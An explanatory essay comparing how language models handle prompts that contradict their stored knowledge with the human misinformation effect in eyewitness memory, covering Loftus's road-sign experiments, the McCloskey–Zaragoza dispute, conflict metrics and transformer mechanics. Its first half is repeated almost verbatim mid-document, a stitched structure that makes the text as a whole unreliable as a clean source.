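# When context overrides a language model's stored knowledge: a comparison with misinformation and human memory

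## What is being compared?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. During training, an algorithm processes an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its predictions. The model learns facts as well as language from this text. For example, given the words "The capital of Hungary is", most models continue with "Budapest". A model's parametric knowledge, or stored knowledge, is what it can answer from its weights alone, with no supporting text in the prompt.

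A model's other source is its context, which is everything in the prompt when it answers, including earlier turns of the conversation and any added documents. Many products add documents automatically. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a database or the web and puts what it finds into the prompt before the model answers. Much of RAG's appeal is that it leaves the weights unchanged, since retraining a model every time the world changes is expensive. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes RAG as a very common way of making models more factual.

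When the two sources disagree, the model's reply sometimes follows the document and sometimes the stored answer. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied a similar conflict in people who witness an event, later meet a false account of it, and then have to say what they saw. They have asked whether people's answers depend on how credible the source of the false account is, whether anyone warned them, how sure they were of their original memory, and whether they had already recalled it once. We can naturally ask the same questions about language models. How much we can learn about models from the human results depends on how similar the two experiments are.

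### Misled witnesses

The standard human experiment goes back to Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*. In the first of their five experiments, 195 students watched 30 colour slides, about three seconds each, in which a red Datsun drives to an intersection, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. About half the students saw a stop sign at the intersection and the rest saw a yield (give-way) sign. They then answered 20 questions. The only one that mattered, the 17th, was whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped "at the stop sign" or, in the other version, "at the yield sign". The question was about the passing car and mentioned the sign as a given. It named the sign that 95 of the students had seen, but the wrong sign for the other 100. After 20 minutes with an unrelated story, the students looked at 15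 pairs of slides and picked from each pair the one they had seen before.

Of the students whose question named the right sign, 75% picked the right slide, compared with 41% of the misled students. Guessing would give 50%.

That 34-point gap exaggerates the effect of misleading information, because a question that names the right sign also reminds people of it. A fairer comparison is with people who read nothing about the sign, and several later experiments included them. In Experiment 2, with 30 people in each group, 19 chose correctly after a neutral question, 13 after a misleading one and 21 after a consistent one. Experiment 5 used a new accident with four critical objects, which a written account could misdescribe (for example, by replacing skis leaning against a tree with a shovel). Its 80 participants were right 70.8% of the time about objects the account had left alone and 55.3% of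 the time about objects it had misdescribed. Compared with a neutral control, misleading information therefore lowered accuracy by 15 to 20 points in these two experiments.

In Experiment 3, Loftus and her colleagues tested 648 students at intervals from zero to one week after the slides, and gave them the questionnaire either straight after the slides or just before the test. Excluding those tested immediately, 46% of misled students chose correctly when the misleading question came early and 31.5% when it came late. Among students who read nothing about the sign, accuracy began as high as 87% and fell to chance by the second day. Loftus and her colleagues concluded that a weaker memory is easier to alter. Students who read the false detail late did so when their memory of the slides had already weakened, and the detail was still fresh at the test. When they read it early, it had time to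 fade along with the slides. The design could not fully separate the effects of the two delays, from slides to questionnaire and from questionnaire to test. A footnote explains that doing so would have taken nearly three times as many students.

Hundreds of studies have since used the same three phases: an original event, later information that includes misleading details, and a memory test. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) describes these phases and notes that researchers measure the result in two ways. Some count how often people forget the original detail, relative to a control group, and others count how often people endorse the false one. The two measures are equivalent when people choose between two slides, but they can differ in free recall, where a witness can forget the yield sign without claiming to have seen a stop sign.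 The term "misinformation effect" covers both, and "misinformation" has a narrower meaning here than in current usage. *False memories to fake news* (Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the word became associated with social media only around 2016, while memory researchers had long used it to mean false information that reaches a person after an event.

There is little doubt that the effect exists, although psychologists still dispute what it reveals about what happens to the original memory. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of work from 1975 to 2025, pooled 480 studies with 59,079 participants. It found an average effect of 0.735 standard deviations, though the effect varied very widely between studies. In *The misinformation effect* (2026), Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, including Loftus, repeated Experiment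 3 online with a car accident staged in the video game Grand Theft Auto. Misled participants again reported the correct sign less often than controls.

### Contradicted models

The model experiment has a similar structure. The researcher asks a question without any supporting passage and records the model's answer. The researcher then asks again with a passage in the prompt that contradicts this answer, and classifies the new reply as matching the first answer, the passage, or neither.

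Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) made an early version of this comparison in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions that came with a passage containing the answer and replaced the answer in the passage with another name. In a passage about the First World War, for example, they changed the country on which the United States declared war from Germany to Taiwan, and the model still answered "Germany". They kept only the questions that the model got right with the original passage. They did not test whether it could answer without a passage, and relied instead on its having seen many of the same questions in training.

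Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, used a more careful procedure. They first asked each model a question without any documents, such as who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is, and had it write a background passage for its answer (Demis Hassabis). They then chose a rival answer of the same type (Jeff Dean) and had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting it. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also asked the tested model the question again, this time with its own background passage, and discarded the question if the answer changed, on the grounds that the stored answer had never been firm. Between 0.7% and 16.6% of answers failed this check, depending on the model and the set of questions. In the final test, the model chose between its own answer, the rival answer and "uncertain".

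*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) shows why the first step is needed. The researchers tested 31 models on six types of fact, using prompts that make a false statement and then ask for the fact, such as one that states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. When the prompt contained no false statement, the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of a single book. Small models also hardly ever gave the true author after the prompt had named a false one, but this doesn't show that they favored the context over stored knowledge, since they may have had no such knowledge. Models above roughly 1.4 billion parameters (another word for weights) recalled at least 85% of capitals and official languages unaided, so for those facts the false statement usually did conflict with something the model had stored.

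Whether a passage causes a conflict depends on the model reading it. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024), the supplied document contradicted the answer Llama2-7B gave without it in 82% of cases for questions about news stories and 33% for trivia questions. For the larger Mixtral-8x7B, the trivia figure was 15%. Researchers who want to compare models on identical questions therefore have to filter the questions more strictly. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) began with 150 exam-style questions in psychology, economics and health. They judged that 142 could support a plausible false document, and ended with 86 that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help.

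Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, sort the disagreements a model can face into three kinds:

- In a context-memory conflict, the context contradicts the model's stored answer. This is the counterpart of the misled witness.
- In an inter-context conflict, pieces of the context contradict each other, as when a search returns two pages with different dates for the same treaty.
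- In an intra-memory conflict, the stored knowledge is itself inconsistent, usually because the training text was, and the model answers differently when the user rewords the question.

Conflict between the context and a model's memory can be hard to separate from inconsistency within the memory itself. If a model gives two different answers depending on how a question is worded, a passage that supports one of them contradicts only the other. When the model appears to adopt the passage's answer, it may be giving an answer it already had stored. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) notes that experimenters have some control over a context-memory conflict because they can change the text in the prompt. They have no such control over inconsistency inside the weights, which is a good reason for consistency checks like those of Xie and colleagues.

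### Putting both on one scale

Most psychologists report a loss of accuracy, while most model researchers report how often the context's answer appears. The plainest number for models is the context-following rate, the share of conflict cases in which the model gives the context's answer. Longpre and colleagues introduced another, the memorization ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of replies with the original answer and p_s the share with the substitute. The memorization ratio excludes replies that match neither, which can change the result considerably. Suppose a model gives the substitute answer from the context in 50% of cases, the original answer in 20% and something else in 30%. Its context-following rate is 50%, but its memorization ratio is 20/70, or 29%, which suggests that the context prevailed 71% of the time.

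Odds are more useful than percentages for comparing effects across studies. The odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p), where p is the proportion correct. If 80% of a control group answer correctly, the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4.0. If 60% do so after misinformation, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds ratio is 4.0/1.5 = 2.67; a ratio of 1 would mean that misinformation made no difference. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here 1.39 for the control group and 0.41 for the misled group. The difference, 0.98, is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. Shifts in log-odds can be added and subtracted whatever the starting accuracy, so a warning that raises the log-odds by 0.5 would reverse about half of the drop in this example.

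The misleading account in Loftus and colleagues' Experiment 5 had an odds ratio of 1.96. The misleading question in their Experiment 2 had an odds ratio of 2.26, which would have been 3.05 if the baseline had been the group given the consistent question.

The same calculation can fail for models. If a researcher keeps only the questions that a model answers correctly, control accuracy is 100% by construction, so the control odds are infinite and the odds ratio is undefined. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) avoids this by keeping every question and comparing models' accuracy with and without false statements in the prompt. This is the closest design to the one used with people, but it includes questions whose answers the model never knew. With models, researchers can also measure log-odds for a single question. Fouilhé and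 colleagues could obtain the probability that a model assigns to each of the two answers, and the difference between the logarithms of those probabilities is the log-odds of one answer against the other. With witnesses, a researcher can only estimate log-odds from the number of people who give each answer.

### Limits of the comparison

The students in 1978 saw one sign once, for three seconds. When Loftus and colleagues had 90 others complete a diagram of the scene right after the slides, only 45% drew or named the correct sign, so some of the misled students may have had little memory of it to lose. By contrast, training text repeats the capital of Poland in countless places, and models recall a fact better the more often it occurs there. The closer human parallel is general knowledge, which a smaller group of human studies has tested. A finding mentioned in the 1978 paper suggests the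 difference may matter. Dooling and Christiaansen gave people false information about a famous person and found that it did more harm early than late, the reverse of the result with road signs. Neither team could explain why.

The two cases also differ in timing. A witness normally reads the false account and answers later from memory, so the false detail has to survive in memory too, whereas a model has the passage in its prompt as it answers and can copy from it. The late questionnaire of Experiment 3 is the human condition closest to this, and misinformation had its largest effect there. For this reason alone, I would not read much into a raw finding that models adopt false details more often than witnesses do.

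## What is being compared?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. During training, an algorithm works through an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its predictions. The model learns facts as well as language from this text, so most models continue "The capital of Hungary is" with "Budapest". A model's stored knowledge, also called parametric knowledge, is what it can answer from its weights alone, with no supporting text in the prompt.

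A model's other source of information is its context, meaning everything in the prompt when it answers, including earlier turns of the conversation and any added documents. Many products add documents automatically. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a database or the web and puts what it finds into the prompt before the model answers. RAG is appealing largely because it leaves the weights unchanged, and retraining a model every time the world changes is expensive. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes RAG as a very common way of making models more factual.

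When the document and the model's stored answer disagree, the reply sometimes follows the document and sometimes the stored answer. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied a roughly similar conflict in people who witness an event, later encounter a false account of it, and then have to say what they saw. They have asked whether the outcome depends on how credible the source of the false account is, whether anyone warned the witness, how sure the witness was of the original memory, and whether the witness had already recalled it. We can ask the same questions about language models, but how much we can learn about them from the human results depends on how similar the two experiments are.

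### Misled witnesses

The standard human experiment goes back to Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*. In the first of their five experiments, 195 students watched 30 colour slides, for about three seconds each, in which a red Datsun drives to an intersection, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. About half the students saw a stop sign at the intersection and the rest saw a yield (give-way) sign. They then answered 20 questions. The critical one, question 17, asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped "at the stop sign" or "at the yield sign", depending on the version. It asked about the passing car and mentioned the sign as if it were an established fact. The question named the sign that 95 of the students had seen, but the wrong sign for the other 100. After spending 20 minutes on an unrelated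 story, the students looked at 15 pairs of slides and picked the slide in each pair that they had seen before.

Among students whose question named the right sign, 75% picked the right slide, compared with 41% of the misled students. Guessing would give 50%.

That 34-point gap overstates how much the misleading question lowered accuracy, because a question that names the right sign also reminds people of it. A fairer comparison is with people who read nothing about the sign, and several later experiments included them. In Experiment 2, with 30 people in each group, 19 chose correctly after a neutral question, 13 after a misleading one and 21 after a consistent one. Experiment 5 used a new accident with four critical objects, some of which a written account misdescribed (for example, it replaced skis leaning against a tree with a shovel). Its 80 participants were right 70.8% of the time about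 objects the account had left alone and 55.3% of the time about objects it had misdescribed. In these two experiments, misleading information lowered accuracy by 15 to 20 points compared with a neutral control.

Experiment 3 tested the effect of delay. The researchers tested 648 students at intervals from zero to one week after the slides, and gave them the questionnaire either right after the slides or just before the test. Excluding students tested immediately, 46% of misled students chose correctly when the misleading question came right after the slides, and 31.5% did when it came just before the test. Among students who read nothing about the sign, accuracy began as high as 87% and fell to chance by the second day. Loftus and colleagues presumed that a weaker memory is easier to alter. An early false detail had time to fade along with the memory of the slides, while a late one was still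 fresh after that memory had weakened. The design could not fully separate the effect of the gap between slides and questionnaire from that of the gap between questionnaire and test, because doing so would have required nearly three times as many students.

Hundreds of studies have since used the same three phases. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) describes them as an original event, later information that includes misleading details, and a memory test. It also notes that researchers measure the result in two ways. Some count how often people lose the original detail, relative to a control group, and others count how often people endorse the false one. The two measures are equivalent when people choose between two slides, but they can differ in free recall, where a witness can forget the yield sign without claiming to have seen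 a stop sign. The term "misinformation effect" covers both. "Misinformation" has a narrower meaning here than in current usage. Memory researchers had long used the word for false information that reaches a person after an event, and it became associated with social media only around 2016, according to *False memories to fake news* (Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues, 2026).

There is little doubt that the misinformation effect exists, but psychologists still disagree about what happens to the original memory. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of work from 1975 to 2025, pooled 480 studies with 59,079 participants and found an average effect of 0.735 standard deviations, with very large variation between studies. In *The misinformation effect* (2026), Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, including Loftus, repeated Experiment 3 online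 with a car accident staged in the video game Grand Theft Auto. Misled participants again reported the correct sign less often than controls.

### Contradicted models

The model experiment has a similar structure. The researcher asks the model a question without any context and records its closed-book answer. The researcher then adds a passage that contradicts this answer to the prompt, asks again, and classifies the reply as matching the closed-book answer, the passage's answer or neither.

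Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They took questions that came with a passage containing the answer and replaced the answer in the passage with another name. For example, they changed a passage about the First World War so that the United States declared war on Taiwan, and the model still answered "Germany". They kept the questions that a model got right with the original passage and treated that answer as the one it had learned, without also asking the question without the passage.

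Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a more careful procedure in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They first asked each model a question without giving it any documents, such as who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is, and had it write out the background to its answer (Demis Hassabis). They then chose a rival answer of the same type, Jeff Dean, and had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting it. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also asked the tested model the question again, this time giving it its own background text. If its answer changed, they dropped the question because they judged that the stored answer had never been firm. Between 0.7% and 16.6% of answers failed this second check, depending on the model and the set of questions. In the final test, the model chose between its own answer, the rival answer and "uncertain".

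*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) shows why the closed-book step is useful. It tested 31 models on six types of fact, using prompts that make a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the correct answer, here the capital of Poland. Some small models hardly ever gave the true author of a book after the prompt had named a false one. But when asked who wrote the books with no false statement in the prompt, the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models scored 0%, so they had no stored answer for the context to override. Models above roughly 1.4 billion parameters (weights) recalled at least 85% of capitals and official languages unaided, so for those facts the false statement usually did conflict with a stored answer.

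Whether a passage conflicts with stored knowledge therefore depends on the model as well as the passage. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) found that the supplied document contradicted Llama2-7B's closed-book answer in 82% of cases for questions about news stories, and in 33% for one set of trivia questions. For the larger Mixtral-8x7B, the trivia figure was 15%. Comparing models on identical questions requires stricter filtering. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) began with 150 exam-style questions in psychology, economics and health. An automated screen passed 142 of them as able to support a plausible false document. The researchers then kept the 86 that each of the five tested models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help.

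Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, sort the disagreements a model can face into three kinds:

- In a context-memory conflict, the context contradicts the model's stored answer. This is the counterpart of the misled witness.
- In an inter-context conflict, pieces of the context contradict each other, as when a search returns two pages with different dates for the same treaty.
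- In an intra-memory conflict, the stored knowledge is itself inconsistent, usually because the training text was, and the model answers differently when the user rewords the question.

Conflict between the context and a model's stored knowledge can be hard to separate from inconsistency within that knowledge. If a model alternates between two answers depending on the wording, a passage may contradict only one of them, and a model that appears to follow the context may be giving an answer it would sometimes have given anyway. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) notes that a context-memory conflict allows some control through the text in the prompt. Inconsistency inside the weights can't be controlled this way, which is a good reason for consistency checks like the one Xie and colleagues used.

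### Putting both on one scale

Psychologists often report a loss of accuracy, while model researchers tend to report how often each answer appears. The plainest number for models is the context-following rate, the share of conflict cases in which the model gives the context's answer. Longpre and colleagues used another, the memorization ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of replies with the original answer and p_s the share with the substitute. The memorization ratio excludes replies that match neither, which can change the result considerably. Suppose a model gives the substitute answer in 50% of cases, the original in 20% and something else in 30%. Its context-following rate is 50%, but its memorization ratio is 20/70, or 29%, which suggests that the model followed the context 71% of the time.

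Odds are more useful than percentages for comparing effects across studies. The odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p), where p is the proportion correct. If 80% of a control group answer correctly, the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4.0. If 60% do so after misinformation, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds ratio is 4.0/1.5 = 2.67; a ratio of 1 would mean that misinformation made no difference. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here 1.39 for the control group and 0.41 for the misled group. The difference, 0.98, is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. One can add and subtract shifts on this scale, so a warning that raised the misled group's log-odds by 0.5 would undo about half of the effect of the misinformation.

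By this measure, the odds ratio was 1.96 for the misleading account in Loftus and colleagues' Experiment 5 and 2.26 for the misleading question in Experiment 2. The Experiment 2 ratio would have been 3.05 with the consistent question as the baseline.

The odds ratio is unusable for models if a researcher keeps only the questions that a model always answers correctly, because control accuracy is then 100% by construction and the odds are infinite. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) avoids this by comparing accuracy on a fixed set of questions with and without false statements in the prompt. That is close to the human design, though it can include questions to which the model never knew the answer. Fouilhé and colleagues could read off the probability that a model assigns to each of the two answers. The difference between the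 logarithms of those probabilities is the log-odds of one answer against the other for a single question. With witnesses, a researcher can only estimate such a quantity by counting how many people give each answer.

### Limits of the comparison

The students in 1978 saw one sign once, for three seconds. When Loftus and colleagues had 90 others complete a diagram of the scene right after the slides, only 45% drew or named the correct sign, so some of the misled students may have had little memory of it to lose. By contrast, a model's training text repeats a fact like the capital of Poland many times, and models recall a fact better the more often it occurs there. The closer human parallel is general knowledge, which a separate group of human studies has tested. A result mentioned in the 1978 paper suggests that this difference matters. Dooling and Christiaansen gave people false information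 about a famous person and found that it did more harm when given early than late, the reverse of the result with road signs, and neither team could explain why.

The two cases also differ in timing. A witness normally reads the false account and answers later from memory, so the false detail has to be remembered too. A model still has the passage in its prompt when it answers and can copy from it. The closest human condition is the late questionnaire in Experiment 3, where misinformation had its largest effect. For these reasons alone, a raw comparison showing that models adopt false details more often than witnesses would mean little.

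The comparison also depends on what counts as a mistake. In the witness experiment, the slide shows what was true, and the misleading detail is false by design. Even there, later information can help, since students whose questionnaire named the right sign did better than those who read nothing about it. For a model, the contradicting text is often the better source. Xu and colleagues trace context-memory conflicts to two main causes: outdated weights, and false text on the web or in conversation. A model that always follows its weights, or always follows the context, will get one of these cases wrong. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of football's world champions, who were Argentina from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match should follow a prompt that reports the result.

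Stored answers can also be wrong from the start. GPT-4 answered 48.7% of one set of questions incorrectly when Xie and colleagues tested it closed-book. They kept these answers in the experiment because a model's weights store errors as well as facts. In one case, the stored answer named Martin Ransohoff as producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the contradicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger, so a model that followed the passage was correcting its own error.

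Researchers score the same behaviour in opposite ways. Longpre and colleagues treat the answer in the altered passage as ideal, and *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) also counts it as the faithful answer. Luo and colleagues count the stored answer as correct, after checking that it is. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) takes both positions. It strengthens the influence of stored knowledge when the context may mislead, and of the context when the stored knowledge may be out of date. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) adds search tasks chosen because the model's confident stored answer is wrong. Following the context 70% of the time could therefore count as success in one of these papers and failure in another. The instructions also differ. Xie and colleagues told their models to answer from the evidence supplied, whereas Loftus and colleagues asked their students to pick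 the slide they had seen, so some of a model's apparent suggestibility may be obedience to instructions.

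## Is the original answer erased or outvoted?

Witnesses can also defer to the experimenter. Someone who remembers a yield sign but has just read about a stop sign in the experimenter's questionnaire may reasonably assume that the experimenter knows better, and so pick the slide with the stop sign even though their memory of the yield sign is intact. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about how much of the misinformation effect comes from such deference and how much from damage to the memory itself. One side devised a test to separate the two, and a version of it would work on language models.

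### The dispute over the witness's memory

In the late 1970s, Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues held that misleading information changes what a witness has stored. *The Fate of Memory* (Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar, 1985) distinguishes two versions of this idea. In destructive updating, the new detail overwrites the old one. In coexistence, both details survive, but the new one suppresses the old so that the witness cannot retrieve it. Psychologists call both outcomes memory impairment because the false account leaves the witness less able to remember the event.

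McCloskey and Zaragoza replied in 1985 that the usual experiment could not show memory impairment. Much of their argument concerned people who never took in the sign, or had forgotten it before they read anything misleading. Suppose 40 people in every 100 remember the sign. In the control group, the other 60 guess, half of them correctly, so 70 choose the right slide. In the misled group, 40 people also remember the sign, but another 40 remember reading about the wrong one and choose that. The remaining 20 guess, half of them correctly, so 50 choose the right slide. Accuracy is 20 points lower, although the misleading text hasn't changed anyone's memory of the slides. People who remember both signs but defer to the questionnaire widen the gap further.

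Their modified test leaves out the suggested item. Participants watched slides of a maintenance man who enters an office and repairs a chair. One slide showed a tool, such as a hammer. The misled group then read a text that called it a screwdriver, while the control group's text called it only a tool. The standard test would offer a hammer and a screwdriver. The modified test offers a hammer and a wrench, which participants had neither seen nor read about. Having read "screwdriver" doesn't help people who never noticed the hammer choose between these, so they have to guess, as they would in the control group. In the example above, both groups would score 70%. If the misled group scores lower, reading about the screwdriver must have made the hammer harder to recognise.

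McCloskey and Zaragoza ran six experiments with this test, found no significant difference in any of them, and concluded that there was no evidence of impairment. Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994) list the six results in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*. On average, people chose correctly 74.5% of the time for control items and 71.5% for items the text had misdescribed, and they did worse on the misdescribed items in four of the six experiments. The difference is small, but the test also understates real damage. If the text had erased the memory of the hammer for 10 of the 40 people who remembered it, those 10 would guess and 5 would still be right. The score would fall from 70% to 65%, only half of the true loss.

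Loftus and colleagues mainly objected to this lack of sensitivity. They cited a thesis by William Benzing, who repeated the experiment but had people distribute points among four tools according to how sure they were. Someone fairly confident of the hammer might give it 70 points and each of the others 10. Misled people did worse whether or not the suggested tool was among the four, but the effect was much smaller when it was not. Loftus and colleagues accepted that a substantial part of the usual effect may come from people who never took in the original and lean towards whatever they read.

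Their other objection was that neither option on the test may match what a misled person remembers. In an earlier study by Loftus, people saw a green car drive past an accident, and some later read that it was blue. When shown a wheel of 30 colours, some of those misled people picked blue and others picked a bluish green. McCloskey and Zaragoza could answer that the people who picked bluish green remembered both colours and deliberately chose one in between. Loftus and colleagues doubted this because people held to their blended memories with great conviction. That is suggestive but hardly decisive, since people can come to sincerely believe a compromise they made deliberately.

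The same reply conceded that no experiment could rule out an intact original trace in a person's mind. I think this concession matters more than either objection. It means that witnesses' reports cannot establish erasure, and that experiments can only test whether misinformation makes the original harder to retrieve.

### Results from 44 modified tests

Payne and colleagues collected 48 uses of the modified test from 13 articles and chapters, then dropped four in which both groups scored too high for any effect to appear. Only 14 of the remaining 44 showed a significant effect, but the combined results showed a clear one. Accuracy averaged 75.8% for control items and 71.7% for misled items, and misled items did worse in 30 of the 40 cases without a tie. Most of the experiments were too small to detect a difference of four points.

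People who can no longer recognise the original still guess correctly half the time, so a four-point difference corresponds to about 8 people in 100 losing the ability to recognise it. The odds ratio is 1.24, compared with roughly 2 for the standard tests from 1978. The comparison is rough because the materials differ, but it agrees with Benzing's result that most of the standard effect disappears when people cannot choose the suggested item.

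The average also depends heavily on the five largest gaps, which range from 12 to 18 points and all come from two studies of children's suggestibility. Without these five, the average falls from 4.1 points to 2.6. Age alone cannot explain them, because Zaragoza's own studies with children mostly found small, non-significant differences.

Payne and colleagues mainly wanted to know why some experiments find impairment and others do not. They found larger effects where control accuracy was higher, with a correlation of 0.54. Control accuracy averaged 81.1% in the cases with a significant effect and 73.6% in the rest. This makes sense, since a control group scoring near 50% has little memory to impair. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a control group that happens to score high will also appear to beat the misled group by more. But chance should also produce about as many large reversals,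 in which misled items do better, and there were very few. Researchers might have left such reversals unpublished, but Payne and colleagues estimated that about 14 significant ones would have to be missing, which they thought unlikely.

Impairment appeared more often when at least a day separated the event from the test, but the longer delay may have had little to do with this. Weaker memories may be easier to disturb, but control accuracy was higher in the long-delay studies than in the short-delay ones, which suggests that memories in the long-delay studies were not weaker. Researchers who plan a long delay usually make the original easier to learn, so that people still remember some of it at the test. In one set of experiments, people saw each slide for 5 seconds before a long delay and 0.3 seconds before a short one.

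### Remembering the detail and mistaking its source

The modified test may miss one kind of impairment. A person who saw a hammer but later read about a screwdriver may think of the screwdriver first and stop there. When the options are a hammer and a wrench, that person has to keep searching and may eventually remember the hammer. A 1989 experiment by Loftus and others fits this account, since people taking the modified test were slower to choose the original item when they had been misled about it. Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994), in *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments*, therefore let people report both items instead.

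In their first experiment, 72 students saw the maintenance-man slides, read an account that misdescribed two of four critical objects, and took a recall test 12 minutes after the slides. They were told that the account was wrong about some details and asked to write down everything they remembered from either source. This meant they didn't have to choose between the hammer and the screwdriver, and had no reason to trust the text over the slides. Students still recalled only 36.8% of the original details that the text had contradicted, compared with 47.2% of the others.

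Guessing could explain part of that gap. A student who doesn't remember the tool but has read "screwdriver" can write that down, while a control student who doesn't remember it may guess "hammer" and be right by luck. To measure this effect, Belli and colleagues tested 36 more people who never saw the critical objects. Their guesses would have been correct 7.8% of the time for control items and 2.8% for misled ones, a difference about half the size of the gap in the main experiment. When the researchers removed the two details that people guessed most often and two that people rarely recalled, the gap remained, at 36.5% for misled items against 49.0% for control items. A third experiment, with 288 students, included the guessing check in its design and again found poorer recall of contradicted details. Students also recalled objects that the text never mentioned no worse than objects it mentioned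 neutrally, so a reminder in the neutral text had not created the difference.

Reading about a different object made students less likely to report the one they had seen, but having seen the original did not make them less likely to report the one in the text. Overall, they reported the text's details far more often. Belli and colleagues suggest that whichever detail comes to mind more easily blocks the other.

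People can also remember both details but be wrong about where each came from. Psychologists use the term "source monitoring" for judging where a memory came from. On this account, a witness who reports the screwdriver may accurately remember it from the text but think it was in the slides. This error can happen without any damage to the memory of the hammer, and even if the witness never noticed the hammer.

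Belli and colleagues tested this directly in their second experiment, with 77 high school students. Students answered two questions about each object, one about what the slides had shown and one about what the story had mentioned. The instructions made it clear that the story contained misleading suggestions. Students reported a detail from the story 103 times, and in 33 of those cases they said they had seen it in the slides. Most of these answers placed the detail in both sources. Some could have been guesses, but students said they had seen the suggested detail on 21% of questions about misdescribed objects, and the equivalent detail on only 6% of questions about control objects, where the story had not supplied it. Deference to the experimenter is a poor explanation, because the students knew the text was unreliable and could report its details separately.

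The human evidence therefore supports several processes. Some people never took in the original and adopt the suggestion, some find the original harder to retrieve, and some misjudge the source of what they remember. A later warning can bring back many original answers, which also counts against overwriting as the general explanation.

### A prompt leaves the weights alone

A false passage in the prompt does not erase a language model's original answer, because replying to a prompt does not change the model's weights. If the user asks the same question in a new conversation without the passage, the computation is the same as before, and the model gives its stored answer again, apart from any randomness in how the program picks words. Within the same conversation, the passage stays in the context and can go on affecting replies.

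*Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* nonetheless describes false statements in the prompt as modifying a model's memory. Its evidence is that accuracy fell while the statements were present. After the statement "Water itself is highly toxic", models did worse when asked directly whether water is poisonous, and also on questions one or more steps removed, such as whether people want to drink water when thirsty. A model cannot get the question about thirst wrong merely by copying a phrase, but the error still concerns what the model infers from the prompt rather than what it has stored. McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection applies more strongly here than it did to witnesses, because the model's weights are demonstrably the same before and after it reads the false statement.

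Knowledge editing, in which engineers alter a model's weights to change a particular fact, is the closer parallel to overwriting. Augenstein notes that it can also unintentionally change other facts and remove rarely mentioned knowledge. Such damage would persist in every later conversation.

### How two answers compete in one computation

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts.

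An attention head moves information between positions. It scores each earlier position by its relevance to the current one, converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and combines information from those positions accordingly. A layer contains many heads, each with its own weights. Given "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", one head might bring information mostly from "London" to the position where the answer begins.

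A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, using fixed weights to transform the list of numbers there. Many researchers have regarded these layers as the main place where a model stores facts.

Each part adds its output to a running total, and the model converts the final total into a score z for every possible next token. The probability of a token is proportional to e^z, so for two candidate answers:

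log(p_London / p_Warsaw) = z_London − z_Warsaw

This difference is the log-odds from the previous section, and it is why "outvoted" is a fair description. Suppose information from the passage adds 3 to London's lead, and information from the model's weights adds 2 to Warsaw's. London then leads by 1, which gives it a probability of 73% if we ignore all other answers. Without the passage, Warsaw leads by 2 and has a probability of 88%. In this example, Warsaw gets the same support from the weights in both cases. The arithmetic is simplified, because later layers take the total from earlier layers as input, so the passage can also change how much support Warsaw receives.

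Researchers have looked for the parts of the model that supply each answer, usually by strengthening, weakening or switching off one part while the model runs and seeing how the two answers shift. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied prompts like the one about Poland in GPT-2 and Pythia models and found that some attention heads promoted the memorised answer while others promoted the one in the context. If these roles were stable, an engineer could turn down the first set of heads to make a model follow its documents more closely, or the second set to make it harder to mislead.

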